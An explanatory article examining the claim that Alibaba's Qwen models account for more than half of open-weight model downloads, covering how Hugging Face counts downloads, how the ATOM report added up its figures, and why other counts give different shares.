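# Qwen's share of open AI model downloads

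## Qwen, open-weight models and the claim of March 2026

Qwen is a family of AI language models from Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Many of the models are free for anyone to download and run on their own machines. In the ATOM report, a study of open models posted in April 2026, researchers Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand counted 942.1 million Qwen downloads up to March 2026, including 153.6 million in February. News coverage added that Qwen had more than half of all downloads of open models. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, described such figures as one measure of influence in the AI race between the United States and China, which is why they get attention outside the AI industry.

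### What it means to publish a model's weights

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The program turns each token into a list of numbers, combines these lists with a very large set of numbers stored in the model, and calculates a probability for every token that could follow. It then picks one, adds it to the text and runs again.

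The stored numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The developer sets them by training the model on a very large body of text (36 trillion tokens in 119 languages for Qwen3, released in 2025). After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. All of the model's abilities, from translating Danish to fixing a bug, come from the weights, and the code around them is short and fairly standard.

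Developers give a model's parameter count in billions, so "8B" means eight billion parameters. The count is a rough guide to what the model costs to run. At the common precision of 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes, so an 8B model needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which an expensive gaming graphics card has. A 0.6B model needs little more than one gigabyte and can run on a phone. The largest model whose weights Alibaba has published has 2.4 trillion parameters and would need 4.8 terabytes, which only a data centre can provide.

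An open-weight model is one whose maker has published its weights, meaning that anyone can copy the files. A model counts as open-weight whatever its licence and whether or not its training data is public. Anyone who has the files can run the model without telling the maker, and can keep running it even if the maker later changes its mind about publishing them.

OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep the weights of their main models on servers they control. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface and get back only the answer. The company sets the price, handles every request and can cut people off, or a government can make it do so. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026. Nobody could impose such a ban on weights already stored on thousands of disks abroad. Cloud companies also host open-weight models and sell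 access to them, so a person can use Qwen every day without ever downloading it.

News stories often call Qwen "open-source", which is a loose use of the term. Open-source software comes with the source code, so that others can see how it works, change it and build it again. Someone who has only a model's weights can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it or check what text it learned from. In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, an August 2025 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert reserved the term "open source" for models released with their training data, training code, saved copies from partway through training, and a permissive licence.

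Few models meet that standard, but the Olmo family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle, does. Willison (2025) singled it out for including the full training data and process, unlike most open-weight models, and Ai2 (2026) describes releasing weights as only one part of its open work. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights and technical papers on its methods, but not the training text. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cautions that a publicly available model is not necessarily open in any meaningful way, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats openness as a matter of degree. Qwen leads downloads of open-weight models by a long way, but its share is zero if only models that are open-source in Lambert's strict sense are counted.

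Access to the weights also lets people change them. The usual way is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents or conversations in Thai. Others train an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to the original ones), merge two models by combining their weights, or compress a model by storing each number less precisely. At 4 bits per parameter, the 8B model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about four. Each method produces a derivative model, and the model it started from is its base model.

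One example of a derivative is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. DeepSeek, a Chinese rival of Alibaba, made it by further training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. In counts of derivatives, "base model" means the parent model. Developers also use the term for a model that has finished its first training but has not yet been taught to follow instructions.

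### Qwen, its rivals and the Hugging Face Hub

Alibaba opened a test version of its chatbot in April 2023 under the name Tongyi Qianwen, and published the first weights, for a 7B model, that August. It followed with Qwen2 in June 2024, Qwen2.5 that September, Qwen3 in April 2025, Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen3.8 in the summer of 2026. Each generation is a range of models. Qwen3, for example, came in eight sizes, from 0.6B to 235B. Rai reported that by August 2026 Alibaba counted more than 460 Qwen models that it had released openly.

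Qwen model names follow a pattern. In Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, "3" is the generation, "VL" (vision and language) means the model handles images as well as text, "2B" means it has two billion parameters, and "Instruct" means it has had extra training in following instructions. Not every Qwen model is open. Alibaba has kept several of its strongest, such as Qwen3-Max, for customers of its own cloud.

Five other families come up again and again in the download figures:

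- Llama, from Meta, was the American family on which much of the world's research and product development rested in 2023 and 2024.
- DeepSeek, from a company of the same name in Hangzhou, consists mainly of very large models, and R1 made it famous in January 2025.
- Mistral, from a French start-up, was the early favourite for fine-tuning in late 2023.
- Gemma is Google's line of smaller open-weight models, which it publishes alongside the closed Gemini.
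- GPT-OSS is a pair of models, 20B and 120B, that OpenAI released in August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2.

Nearly all open-weight models reach the public through one website, the Hugging Face Hub. The company Hugging Face hosts model files, much as GitHub hosts code. Each model has a page with its files, a description, a licence and a download counter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calls the Hub the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019.

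Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models for 2025, and by August 2026 the number of models had reached 2.96 million, according to theCUBE Research. In Hugging Face's figures, the 200 most popular models, about one in ten thousand, drew 49.6% of all downloads, so a researcher can cover much of the traffic by tracking the few hundred most downloaded models. Hugging Face's counts do not include downloads from ModelScope, Alibaba's own site for distributing model weights.

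### How the claim came together

The 942.1 million is a running total. Lambert and Brand selected roughly 1,500 language models, took each one's download figures from Hugging Face, and added them up by maker. Hugging Face counts a download when its servers receive a request for certain files, so an automated system that fetches the same model every night adds to the total every night. The 153.6 million is the same sum for February 2026 alone. That is about 5.5 million a day, and a sixth of Qwen's total since 2023.

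Both of those numbers are in the ATOM report. The phrase "more than half" spread through coverage of the report in the *South China Morning Post*, the Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba bought in 2016. By 10 April, two days after Lambert and Brand posted their study, the technology site Gizmochina (2026) had reported all three figures together and given Qwen "over 50% of total downloads". That total could mean downloads of the 1,500 models, their downloads in one month, or downloads of everything on the Hub, and Qwen's share depends on which is used.

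Right after giving the 942 million figure, Gizmochina also said Qwen had more than double the combined downloads of the next eight makers. This cannot be true of the running total. Lambert and Brand put Meta at 476.0 million, and DeepSeek and Mistral at 128.2 and 124.3 million as early as January. Those three alone add up to 728.5 million, more than half of Qwen's 942 million. The comparison can at most be true of a single month's downloads.

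A similar claim appeared at the start of 2026, when Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that Qwen had more downloads in December 2025 than all the other organisations he was tracking combined. He named eight: Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), Moonshot and MiniMax. *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), a notice of 13 January on a website of Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, names the same eight and credits the 700 million downloads to the Qwen team.

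Neither list names Google, although Google's models drew far more downloads than Meta's in 2026 by Hugging Face's own count. In about three months, the claim had grown considerably, from a lead over eight named rivals in one month to more than half of all downloads.

The count has since grown well past a billion. In August 2026, Hugging Face put Qwen's downloads for that year alone at 2.045 billion, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, while Alibaba cited more than 3 billion.

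### Who did the counting, and why

ATOM stands for American Truly Open Models. Lambert launched the project in August 2025 with the essay in Interconnects, having first called it the American DeepSeek Project. He argues that researchers outside the big companies need models they can take apart and retrain, and that many new techniques come out of that work. If the best such models are Chinese, he argues, students, academics and start-ups will organise their work around them, and the Chinese companies that built them will gain the resulting standing.

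Lambert also worried about hidden backdoors and about answers that follow Chinese censorship. As a remedy, he proposed funding at least one American laboratory devoted to open models and equipping it with 10,000 or more leading-edge processors. He counted five Chinese laboratories whose models already matched or beat the best American open model.

Download figures were part of the evidence from the beginning, when Lambert collected daily counts for six model makers for the essay. The list grew to 1,152 models by January 2026 and to the ATOM report's 1,500 by April. He presented the report on Interconnects as a companion to the essay, which he called "arguably a manifesto" for American investment.

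He has worked at several of the organisations involved. After a doctorate at Berkeley, he joined Hugging Face in 2022 and moved to Ai2 in October 2023, where he worked on Olmo until he left in 2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he says he also backs open models because of the danger that control over AI ends up in very few hands. He predicts that China will be the global home of AI research within a few years.

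Brand works at Prime Intellect, a start-up whose business is training and adapting open models. Brand and Lambert now record a monthly podcast, *Interconnects*. Lambert (2026) sounded more hopeful there in December, when he took Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, as a sign that the American side might be catching up.

Large Chinese download numbers are useful to people who argue that America is losing ground. Lambert also had a competing product, though a small one. Olmo and Ai2's other models drew 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. These interests are a good reason to examine which models Lambert and Brand chose to count, but a weaker reason to doubt that Qwen came first. Hugging Face hosts all the competitors, and its own tally for 2026 up to August has Qwen at nearly five times Google's 418 million downloads and nine times Meta's 227 million. Lambert and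 Brand also keep their list of models public, so others can check the selection. Since August 2026 they have published the counts on a dashboard that updates daily, which they describe in Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

Hugging Face's tally and theirs use the same counters, though, so a flaw in the counters would affect both. Lambert called downloads "a very noisy metric" in Interconnects, but he uses them because he knows of nothing better.

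## What Hugging Face counts as a download

Much of the noise Lambert complained of comes from how Hugging Face counts file requests as downloads. One automated program can make thousands of requests, while a company with a million customers may make only one.

### The query-file rule

Each model on the Hub has a repository, which is a folder of files. A large model's weights would be unwieldy in a single file, so the maker splits them into several, sometimes dozens. Smaller files hold the settings, the licence and the rules for cutting text into tokens. If Hugging Face counted every file, a model with its weights in 50 files would gain at least 50 downloads each time someone fetched it, while a model with its weights in one file would gain only a handful.

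Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for only one or a few files in each repository, which it calls query files. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the usual query file is config.json, a short text file that lists the model's settings, such as its number of layers. Software normally reads this file before it loads the weights, so a request for it suggests that a program is loading the model.

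Some software libraries rely on other files, and their developers can propose a rule of their own. The main variants are these:

| Type of repository | Requests that count |
|---|---|
| No library specified | config.json, config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml or meta.yaml |
| NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit | every file ending in .nemo |
| GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, popular on home computers | every GGUF file |
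| Diffusers, a library for image generators | model_index.json, and weight files in the top folder |

The GGUF rule can count the same person several times. A publisher often offers one model at several levels of compression, each in its own GGUF file. Each file counts separately, so someone who copies a whole repository of 12 files adds 12 downloads. Hugging Face accepts the error because most people download a single file.

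Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which return only details such as the file's size and version. Someone who requests only the config.json of Qwen3's 235B model therefore adds as much to Qwen's total as someone who fetches all 470 gigabytes of weights.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses Hugging Face's own counts, so its figures also follow the narrower query-file rule. It defines a download more loosely, as "any HTTP request to the model file hosting endpoint", and refers readers to Hugging Face's documentation for details. Read literally, that definition would count each piece of the weights separately, and large models would have far higher counts than they do.

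Hugging Face had published the rule by October 2024 and seems to have kept it since. *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* (Friedman, 2026), a newsletter article based on data from July, describes the same system of counting GET and HEAD requests for selected files. Friedman found that among the 3,000 most downloaded models of all kinds, 55.4% of downloads went to models for Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. Qwen, Llama and most of their rivals work with Transformers, so differences between libraries should affect Qwen's share less than they affect a comparison of, say, language models with image generators.

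The rule can also miss real downloads. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, the developer of two models from OpenSearch-AI asked why both had shown zero downloads for months, even though both repositories had a config.json. A "colpali" tag was the cause, and the count appeared once the developer removed it. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, another publisher got a count only after adding a dummy settings file that had nothing to do with the model. A count stuck at zero is easy to spot, so it is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in a family as popular as Qwen.

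### Loading a model that is already on the disk

Transformers and similar software save downloaded files in a folder called a cache, so the computer doesn't have to download several gigabytes again each time a program starts. Hugging Face's documentation and code suggest that later loads from the cache can still count as downloads, although someone replying in the forum thread about the OpenSearch-AI models claimed that only the first load counts.

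According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, a guide to the settings of its download software, loading a saved file still triggers a request to check for a newer version. The code itself, in Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, makes this check with a HEAD request to the file's ordinary address. When a program loads a model by name, the steps are as follows:

1. The software sends the Hub a HEAD request for config.json.
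2. The server returns the file's size and a fingerprint, a short code that changes whenever the contents change.
3. If the cache already has a file with that fingerprint, the software uses it. If not, it sends a GET request and saves the result.
4. The software repeats the procedure for the weights, which for most language models are not query files and so add nothing to the count.

The first step, a HEAD request for config.json, happens at every load, and Hugging Face counts these requests as downloads. Each load of a saved copy should therefore add one download, even though no part of the model is transferred. Hugging Face does not state this, but it follows from the rule and the code together. Taken literally, the rule would also count two downloads for a first-time user, one for the HEAD request and one for the GET request that follows. It is unclear whether Hugging Face merges the two.

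An old thread on the forum, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, fits this reading. A user had just uploaded a private model and noticed that it showed 11 downloads, though they had never used it. Hugging Face replied that every load through the standard Transformers command counted as a download, including loads by its own hosted service, which ran models for visitors to the site. It offered to look into excluding its own loads.

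Programmers can prevent the check by switching the software to offline mode or using the local-files-only option mentioned in Hugging Face's *Downloading files*. They can also specify an exact version of the model by its 40-character code, and the software will then load the saved copy, if there is one, without checking. None of these is the default, so a beginner who copies the standard two lines of code will send a request every time.

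### A software test and a company with a million users

Software developers rely heavily on automated tests. When someone proposes a change to a program, a server starts up, installs the program and runs a series of checks. If the program works with language models, some checks have to load one. The developers only want to know whether the code runs, so they can use any model, and a very small one saves time.

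Suppose a project runs its tests 40 times a day, and each run loads Qwen3-0.6B ten times. If each load makes one counted request, the project generates 400 downloads a day, or 146,000 a year, without anyone asking the model a question. A thousand such projects would have generated 11.2 million downloads in February 2026, about 7% of Qwen's 153.6 million for the month, and about 13,700 could have generated the full total.

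A company building a customer-service assistant on the 235B model might download the weights once, store them on its own network and copy them to 200 servers. Even if a million people use the assistant for a year, the company adds one download to Qwen's total, or two if the HEAD request counts separately, which is fewer than the software project adds in its first morning.

The number of downloads the company adds depends on how its engineers set up the servers. If each of the 200 servers loaded the model by name from the Hub and restarted once a day, the assistant would add 73,000 downloads a year with the same million users.

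Lambert and Brand acknowledge that automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the totals, particularly for small models, and that a large deployment may count only once. Cloud companies that keep their own copies of the weights cause the same undercount. The two errors are unlikely to cancel out, because tests mostly inflate the counts for small models, while private copies reduce the counts for large ones. Lambert and Brand removed sudden spikes from the older part of their data, but a test that loads a model 400 times every day does not cause a spike.

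The volume of downloads suggests that much of the real traffic is automated, though the share is hard to tell from outside. Friedman counted 2.81 billion downloads in 30 days for the 3,000 most popular models, including models other than language models. Hugging Face reported 13 million users for 2025, so that is 216 downloads per user in a month. The actual number per person is somewhat lower, because people can download most models without an account. But the most popular model, a small one for comparing the meaning of sentences, had 255.4 million downloads in those 30 days. That is nearly 100 a second, more than people downloading files by hand could plausibly account for.

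AI coding agents, which write and run code on a user's behalf, now add to the traffic. In a data release that runs to June 2026, Hugging Face put the agents' requests so far at tens of millions, including searches and uploads as well as downloads. That is still small compared with billions of downloads a month.

All of this can happen without cheating. Automated tests are a normal part of engineering, and Hugging Face supports them. In June 2026 it introduced accounts specifically for automated systems (*Changelog*, 2026). But *Models Download Stats* mentions no limit on repeated requests, so under the published rule, a script that requested one config.json every second would add 86,400 downloads a day.

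Repeated requests do not necessarily change Qwen's share. Suppose people downloaded Qwen models 100 million times and all rival models combined 100 million times. If automated loads tripled both totals, Qwen would still have half, but if they tripled only Qwen's, its share would rise to 75%. The inflation therefore matters for the claim of "more than half" only if developers choose Qwen for their tests more often than people choose it for other work. That is plausible, given how many very small models Alibaba publishes, but it can't be checked from the download counts, which don't separate tests from downloads by people.

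Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the company's download figures are "not deduplicated by user". Hugging Face sells large customers a log of every request for their own models, with the type of request, the country, the software and a scrambled code for the user or internet address. Alibaba could use such a log to separate HEAD requests from GET requests and estimate how many different users and machines account for Qwen's total. Lambert and Brand, like everyone else outside Alibaba and Hugging Face, have only the totals.

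### The stricter rule for datasets

Hugging Face counts downloads differently for datasets, the collections of text, images or other material that people use to train and test models. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, all requests that one internet address makes for a dataset's files within five minutes count as a single download. Both GET and HEAD requests count, as they do for models.

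Under this rule, if the ten loads in each run of the software project above came from one address within five minutes, they would count as one download, and the daily total would fall from 400 to 40. Since a day has 288 five-minute periods, a single address could add at most about 288 downloads a day to any one dataset, whereas the rule for models sets no such limit.

Merging by address can undercount or overcount use. A class of 30 students who load the same dataset through a university's shared connection may count as one download, and a test that runs every ten minutes still adds 144 downloads a day. Merging would still give only a rough measure of how many places use a model, though a better one than the current count.

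Before September 2024, Hugging Face counted a dataset download each time a program loaded the dataset with the company's standard command, but excluded the company's own automated tests on GitHub. So Hugging Face knew well before the ATOM report that such tests could distort download counts, and had corrected for some of them. Its published rule for models includes neither that exclusion nor the five-minute limit.

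### All-time totals that went down

Hugging Face keeps two counters for each model. One covers the last 30 days and naturally falls when interest fades. The other covers the whole period since the model appeared, and should only ever rise or stand still. In June 2026 it fell for at least three popular models. A developer who recorded the counters every day reported the following figures in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026):

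| Model | 8 June | 9 June | 13 June | Fall in five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 19,329,213 | 18,001,904 | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 11,018,594 | 10,782,371 | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 6,288,488 | 5,999,035 | 10.4% |

Qwen3.5-4B's download count fell by 1.7 million over those five days, from 19.70 to 18.00 million. The gross loss was probably larger, since new requests for the model presumably kept adding to the count. The totals also fell at each reading, which suggests a process lasting several days rather than a single overnight correction.

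A Hugging Face staff member replied that this was a "known issue" and that a team was working on it, but gave no cause. The company's June changelog lists no change to how it counts downloads. Another forum user suggested several possible causes, including the removal of bot requests, a correction of old records and a software fault. If Hugging Face was removing bot requests, the earlier totals were too high, possibly including those in the ATOM report. If a fault was deleting valid records, the later totals are too low.

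The counters had failed before. In June 2025, according to the same thread, Hugging Face staff confirmed a bug that had stopped both from updating properly. That was during the period the ATOM report covers, whereas the falls of June 2026 came about three months after its last figures and matter more for later counts. Lambert and Brand calculate each recent month's downloads by subtracting one all-time total from the next, so a falling counter can make a month look weaker than it was or produce a negative number of downloads.

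Qwen would have kept its lead even after a large correction. If Hugging Face cut the whole 942.1 million by 8.6%, as it did for Qwen3.5-4B, 861 million would remain, against 476.0 million for Meta with no cut. Hugging Face warns researchers that download counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings and absolute comparisons, because caching and other technical arrangements affect them. A lead of nearly two to one is too large to count as a fine-grained ranking, but the warning about absolute comparisons does apply to the 942.1 million, and its decimal place means very little.

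## How the 942 million was added up, and what it is half of

Qwen's 942.1 million downloads are 46% of the 2.04 billion that Lambert and Brand counted for the makers they follow. That is less than half, but far more than any other maker's share. In February 2026 alone, Qwen received 68% of the downloads that went to it and eight selected rivals. Both shares depend on which models Lambert and Brand track and on how they cleaned up the older part of their data.

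### The tracked models

Lambert and Brand follow every prominent open language model released since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A model qualifies if it takes in and produces text, even if it also handles images, so Qwen's VL models count. Each variant is listed separately, and the Qwen3 generation alone has 66 entries.

These rules exclude some of the most downloaded models on the Hub. The count leaves out embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare its meaning with that of other texts. It also leaves out image generators, as well as classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as spam and not spam. GPT-2 is too old to be included. Lambert and Brand also exclude copies of tracked models that other people have repackaged for home computers, in formats such as GGUF.

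They argue that small, specialised models can dominate the download numbers while having little effect on the technology's progress. They are right about the numbers, since the embedding model at the top of Friedman's list was downloaded far more often in 30 days than all the tracked Qwen models together were in February. Excluding these models makes sense if the aim is to learn which language models developers choose. But it means the 2.04 billion downloads cover only prominent language models, while much of the news coverage referred to open models in general.

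Which models count as "prominent" is a matter of judgement. Lambert and Brand picked about one in 2,000 of the nearly three million models on the Hub. In January, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that his Qwen figure covered "every meaningful Qwen LLM", so the count for Alibaba should be close to complete. Any missing models are more likely to come from obscure makers. Adding them would lower Qwen's share, but probably not by much, because a few hundred popular models account for so many of the downloads.

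Qwen's share also depends on who gets credit for a derivative. Lambert and Brand assign each model to a region by the headquarters of the organisation that released it, and their totals for individual makers seem to follow the same principle. Under that principle, DeepSeek would get credit for the 23 million downloads that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model it trained further, had by late March 2026. Crediting them to Alibaba would raise Qwen's share of the running total from 46% to 47%.

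The list has also grown since the spring. In August 2026 Interconnects described it as a "core few thousand" language models, so a Qwen share calculated from the new dashboard is a share of downloads across more models than the 942.1 million covered.

### Two sets of data joined in the summer of 2025

Hugging Face's public counters show a model's current totals but not its history. To draw a curve that starts in 2023, Lambert and Brand used monthly data that Hugging Face gave them for November 2023 to 10 July 2025. It covers six organisations: Alibaba's Qwen team, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Since early July 2025, Lambert and Brand have run their own program, which reads every public model's all-time counter once a day.

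The older data contained sudden, unexplained jumps. Lambert and Brand removed them with a standard test based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values.

Suppose a model had these daily downloads in one week, sorted by size: 90, 100, 105, 110, 115, 120 and 900. The lower quartile, which separates the lowest quarter of the days from the rest, is 100, and the upper quartile is 120. The interquartile range is the difference between them, 20. The outlier of 900 doesn't affect this range, which would still be 20 if the busiest day had brought nine million downloads.

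Lambert and Brand multiply the range by 2.5, which gives 50 in this example. They treat any day more than 50 below the lower quartile or above the upper one as an outlier, so the normal band runs from 50 to 170. Of the seven days, only the one with 900 falls outside it. Statisticians more often multiply by 1.5, which would narrow the band to between 70 and 150.

Lambert and Brand do not specify what they do with outliers. Deleting the day would cut the week's total from 1,540 to 640, while lowering its count to the top of the band would leave 810. The filter catches spikes from a real rush of interest after a launch as well as those from runaway scripts.

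From August 2025 on, they add unfiltered monthly downloads from their own readings to the filtered total. The curve therefore continues smoothly, but it excludes a spike from 2024 and counts a similar one from 2026 in full.

This helps makers whose downloads came late, as Qwen's did. At the start of September 2025, Qwen had 325.4 million downloads and Llama had 323.7 million. Qwen gained another 616.7 million over the next six months, so at least 65% of its total never went through the filter. Llama gained 152.3 million in the same period, or 32% of its total.

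The series appears to leave out some of Llama's downloads. In an appendix, Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of late March 2026. The 17 Llama models on those lists total 508.7 million downloads, but the series counts only 476.0 million for the whole Llama family through the end of February. March probably accounts for about 25 million of the difference, based on Llama's average over the previous six months. The rest may be downloads that the filter removed or that date from before November 2023, when the series begins. Llama would have to double its total to match Qwen, so the uneven filtering does not change which family leads, but it could shift the 46% by a few points.

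Lambert and Brand label each running total with the first day of a month, so the "March 2026" total covers downloads through the end of February. Subtracting February's 153.6 million leaves 788.5 million at the end of January. That roughly fits the 700 million that the Qwen team announced earlier that month, according to China Daily (2026).

### Qwen's share of the running total

By March 2026, Chinese makers had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American makers 723 million and European makers 163 million. Together they had 2.04 billion. Qwen's share varies with the group:

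| Group | Cumulative downloads | Qwen's share |
|---|---|---|
| All tracked makers in the three regions | 2.04 billion | 46% |
| Chinese makers | 1.15 billion | 82% |
| Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI | about 1.75 billion | about 54% |

The last row is approximate because the latest totals for DeepSeek and Mistral are from January. Lambert and Brand show those five families in their main chart of makers, and Qwen had more than half of the combined total for the lines in that chart.

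In the 25 May revision of their study, Lambert and Brand do not put Qwen's share of the running total above half. They do write that the leading region in each period had more than 50% of downloads, and China's share of the 2.04 billion is 56%. Gizmochina's "over 50% of total downloads" could come from China's share, from the five families or from the February figures.

Index.vn, a Vietnamese news site, equated the running total of 942.1 million with more than half of all open-source AI downloads worldwide, which is wrong even for the tracked models. It also put downloads of American models in February at about 56 million. In Lambert and Brand's study, 56 million is the total downloads of newer American entrants, such as Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM, since August 2025, and it excludes Meta.

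A different total in the study makes the share less certain. Lambert and Brand write that their tracked models had "over 3 billion downloads" between November 2023 and March 2026. That is almost a billion more than the sum of the three regions, and they do not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the 3 billion includes the spikes that the filter removed, though the filter would then have removed a very large part of the older data. The missing early history of makers outside the original six may also account for some of the difference. Makers from outside the three regions cannot account for much of it, since their most popular model, Falcon-7B-Instruct from Abu Dhabi, had 26.7 million downloads.

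Qwen's share of the 3 billion downloads would be 31% if none of the missing downloads were Qwen's, and 63% if all of them were. To reach half, Qwen would need about 58% of the missing downloads. That is unlikely if they come from the filtered period, which ended in July 2025, when Llama was still about level with Qwen.

Lambert and Brand's figures by model size also point to a share below half. Qwen has 44% of downloads of models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and these make up about three-quarters of all tracked downloads. To reach 50% overall, Qwen would need 68% of the downloads of larger models, but DeepSeek alone has 47% of downloads among the very largest.

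### February 2026 and the eight rivals

The monthly figures are much better for Qwen. Lambert and Brand compare its 153.6 million downloads in February with 71.2 million for "the next eight major organizations". They name the eight only for December 2025, but the February group is presumably the same: Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) and MiniMax. The last six had 32.8 million downloads between them in February, which leaves 38.4 million for Meta and DeepSeek.

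These eight are not the next eight by downloads. Google and Microsoft are missing, although Lambert and Brand track both. One small Google model, Gemma-3-1B-it, had 34.9 million downloads by late March 2026, more than Nvidia's whole model family had received since August 2025. MiniMax's most downloaded model in its size class had 1.9 million.

Lambert and Brand give no monthly figure for Google, but Hugging Face's own count provides a high estimate. According to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*, Hugging Face recorded 418 million downloads for Google in the first seven months of 2026, or about 60 million a month. The February figure for the Google models that Lambert and Brand track is probably well below that, because Hugging Face did not restrict its count to their list and the seven months include the period after Google released Gemma 4 in the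 spring.

| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 87.5 million | 153.6 million |
| Eight rivals combined | 61.3 million | 71.2 million |
| Qwen's share of the nine | 59% | 68% |
| Qwen's share with 60 million added for Google | 42% | 54% |
| Downloads by other makers that would bring Qwen down to half | 26.2 million | 82.4 million |

Qwen still has more than half of February's downloads when Google's are included. Microsoft and all the smaller makers together would have needed another 22.4 million downloads that month to bring Qwen down to half. Ai2 and IBM could not have contributed much of that, since their combined total was only 23.4 million in about eight months.

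Qwen probably had more than half of the downloads in December too, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. If Google is counted at 60 million, Qwen falls well short of half, but the running totals suggest that this is far too high for the tracked models. Subtracting Meta, OpenAI and the newer entrants from the American total of 723 million leaves about 112 million for Google and Microsoft over 28 months. The true remainder is somewhat higher, because some of the subtracted figures run into March. To bring Qwen's share down to half in December, the missing makers would have needed 26.2 million downloads that month, nearly a quarter of Google and Microsoft's total for the whole period.

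Lambert and Brand acknowledge that February may have been an unusually good month for Qwen, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 then. They add that the comparison holds for other periods and give December as an example. Qwen was ahead in December, but by a factor of 1.4, so "more than double" applies only to February.

The new models do not seem to explain much of the jump by themselves. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had 5.0 million downloads in its first 30 days and the 4B model had 2.4 million, while the largest, with 397 billion parameters, had 2.1 million by late March. Even if all 9.5 million had come in February, they would account for only a seventh of the 66.1 million increase in Qwen's monthly downloads since December. Without them, Qwen's share of the nine makers' downloads would be 67% instead of 68%. Other Qwen3.5 models would add to this, and a launch can also lead people to download older models,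 for instance to compare them with the new ones. A burst of automated requests may also have contributed, since the data for these months were not filtered.

At the end of February, Qwen was still short of half of the running total, about 152 million downloads behind all other tracked makers combined. It had gained 82.4 million on the eight rivals that month, and at that pace it would have reached half by late April 2026. If Google had instead been getting 60 million downloads a month, Qwen would have needed until late September.

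## Why other counts give different totals

In several other counts of Hugging Face downloads, Qwen's share ranges from 4.6% to 51%. The lowest figure comes from a count that includes all kinds of models and ignores most repeated requests. The highest comes from one that includes only language models and counts copies that other people made as Alibaba's. Alibaba and Hugging Face have also published totals in the billions, more than twice the ATOM report's 942.1 million.

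### One download per user per day

Lambert and Brand had only totals, but Longpre and colleagues could use Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors work at the company. Because these records distinguish between users, the researchers could count each user at most once a day. A test server that loads a model 400 times a day then adds only one download a day, provided Hugging Face recognises it as a single user.

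They also left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That removed more than half of the 1.88 million models then on the Hub, but the remaining 851,000 had 97.6% of all downloads. They counted 2.2 billion downloads over a little more than five years. Friedman's July 2026 sample, which includes repeats, contains 2.81 billion downloads from 30 days.

Old models caused a further problem, because automated systems go on loading them long after people have lost interest. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, loads Meta's small OPT-125M as part of its own tests, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. For their rankings, Longpre and colleagues therefore counted downloads only during a model's first year. They found these shares:

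| | Whole period | Models created August 2024 to August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual users | 38.7% | 33.8% |
| International and online groups | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| United States | 27.5% | 15.8% |
| China | 6.3% | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek alone | 2.3% | 9.6% |
| Qwen alone | 2.3% at most | 4.6% |

Qwen is not among the top ten developers by downloads for the whole period, so its share was at most the tenth developer's 2.3%. Many of the downloads in those years were of image generators and older American models for comparing or classifying text, none of which the ATOM report tracks.

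The 4.6% also leaves out copies of Qwen models uploaded by others, because downloads in this ranking count for whoever uploaded the files. The community account of LM Studio, a program for running models on a home computer, ranked first with 16.4%, thanks to its repackaged versions of other makers' models. One compressed copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B drew 0.9% of downloads, none of which counted toward Qwen's share.

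### What repeats do to the shares

Longpre and colleagues also run a public dashboard, which uses Hugging Face's ordinary counters. They say its results differ slightly from those in their paper, but the difference is large for new models. According to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, the dashboard showed 2.7 billion downloads (44.2%) for China and 1.7 billion (27.9%) for the United States. In the paper, China has 17.1% and the United States 15.8%.

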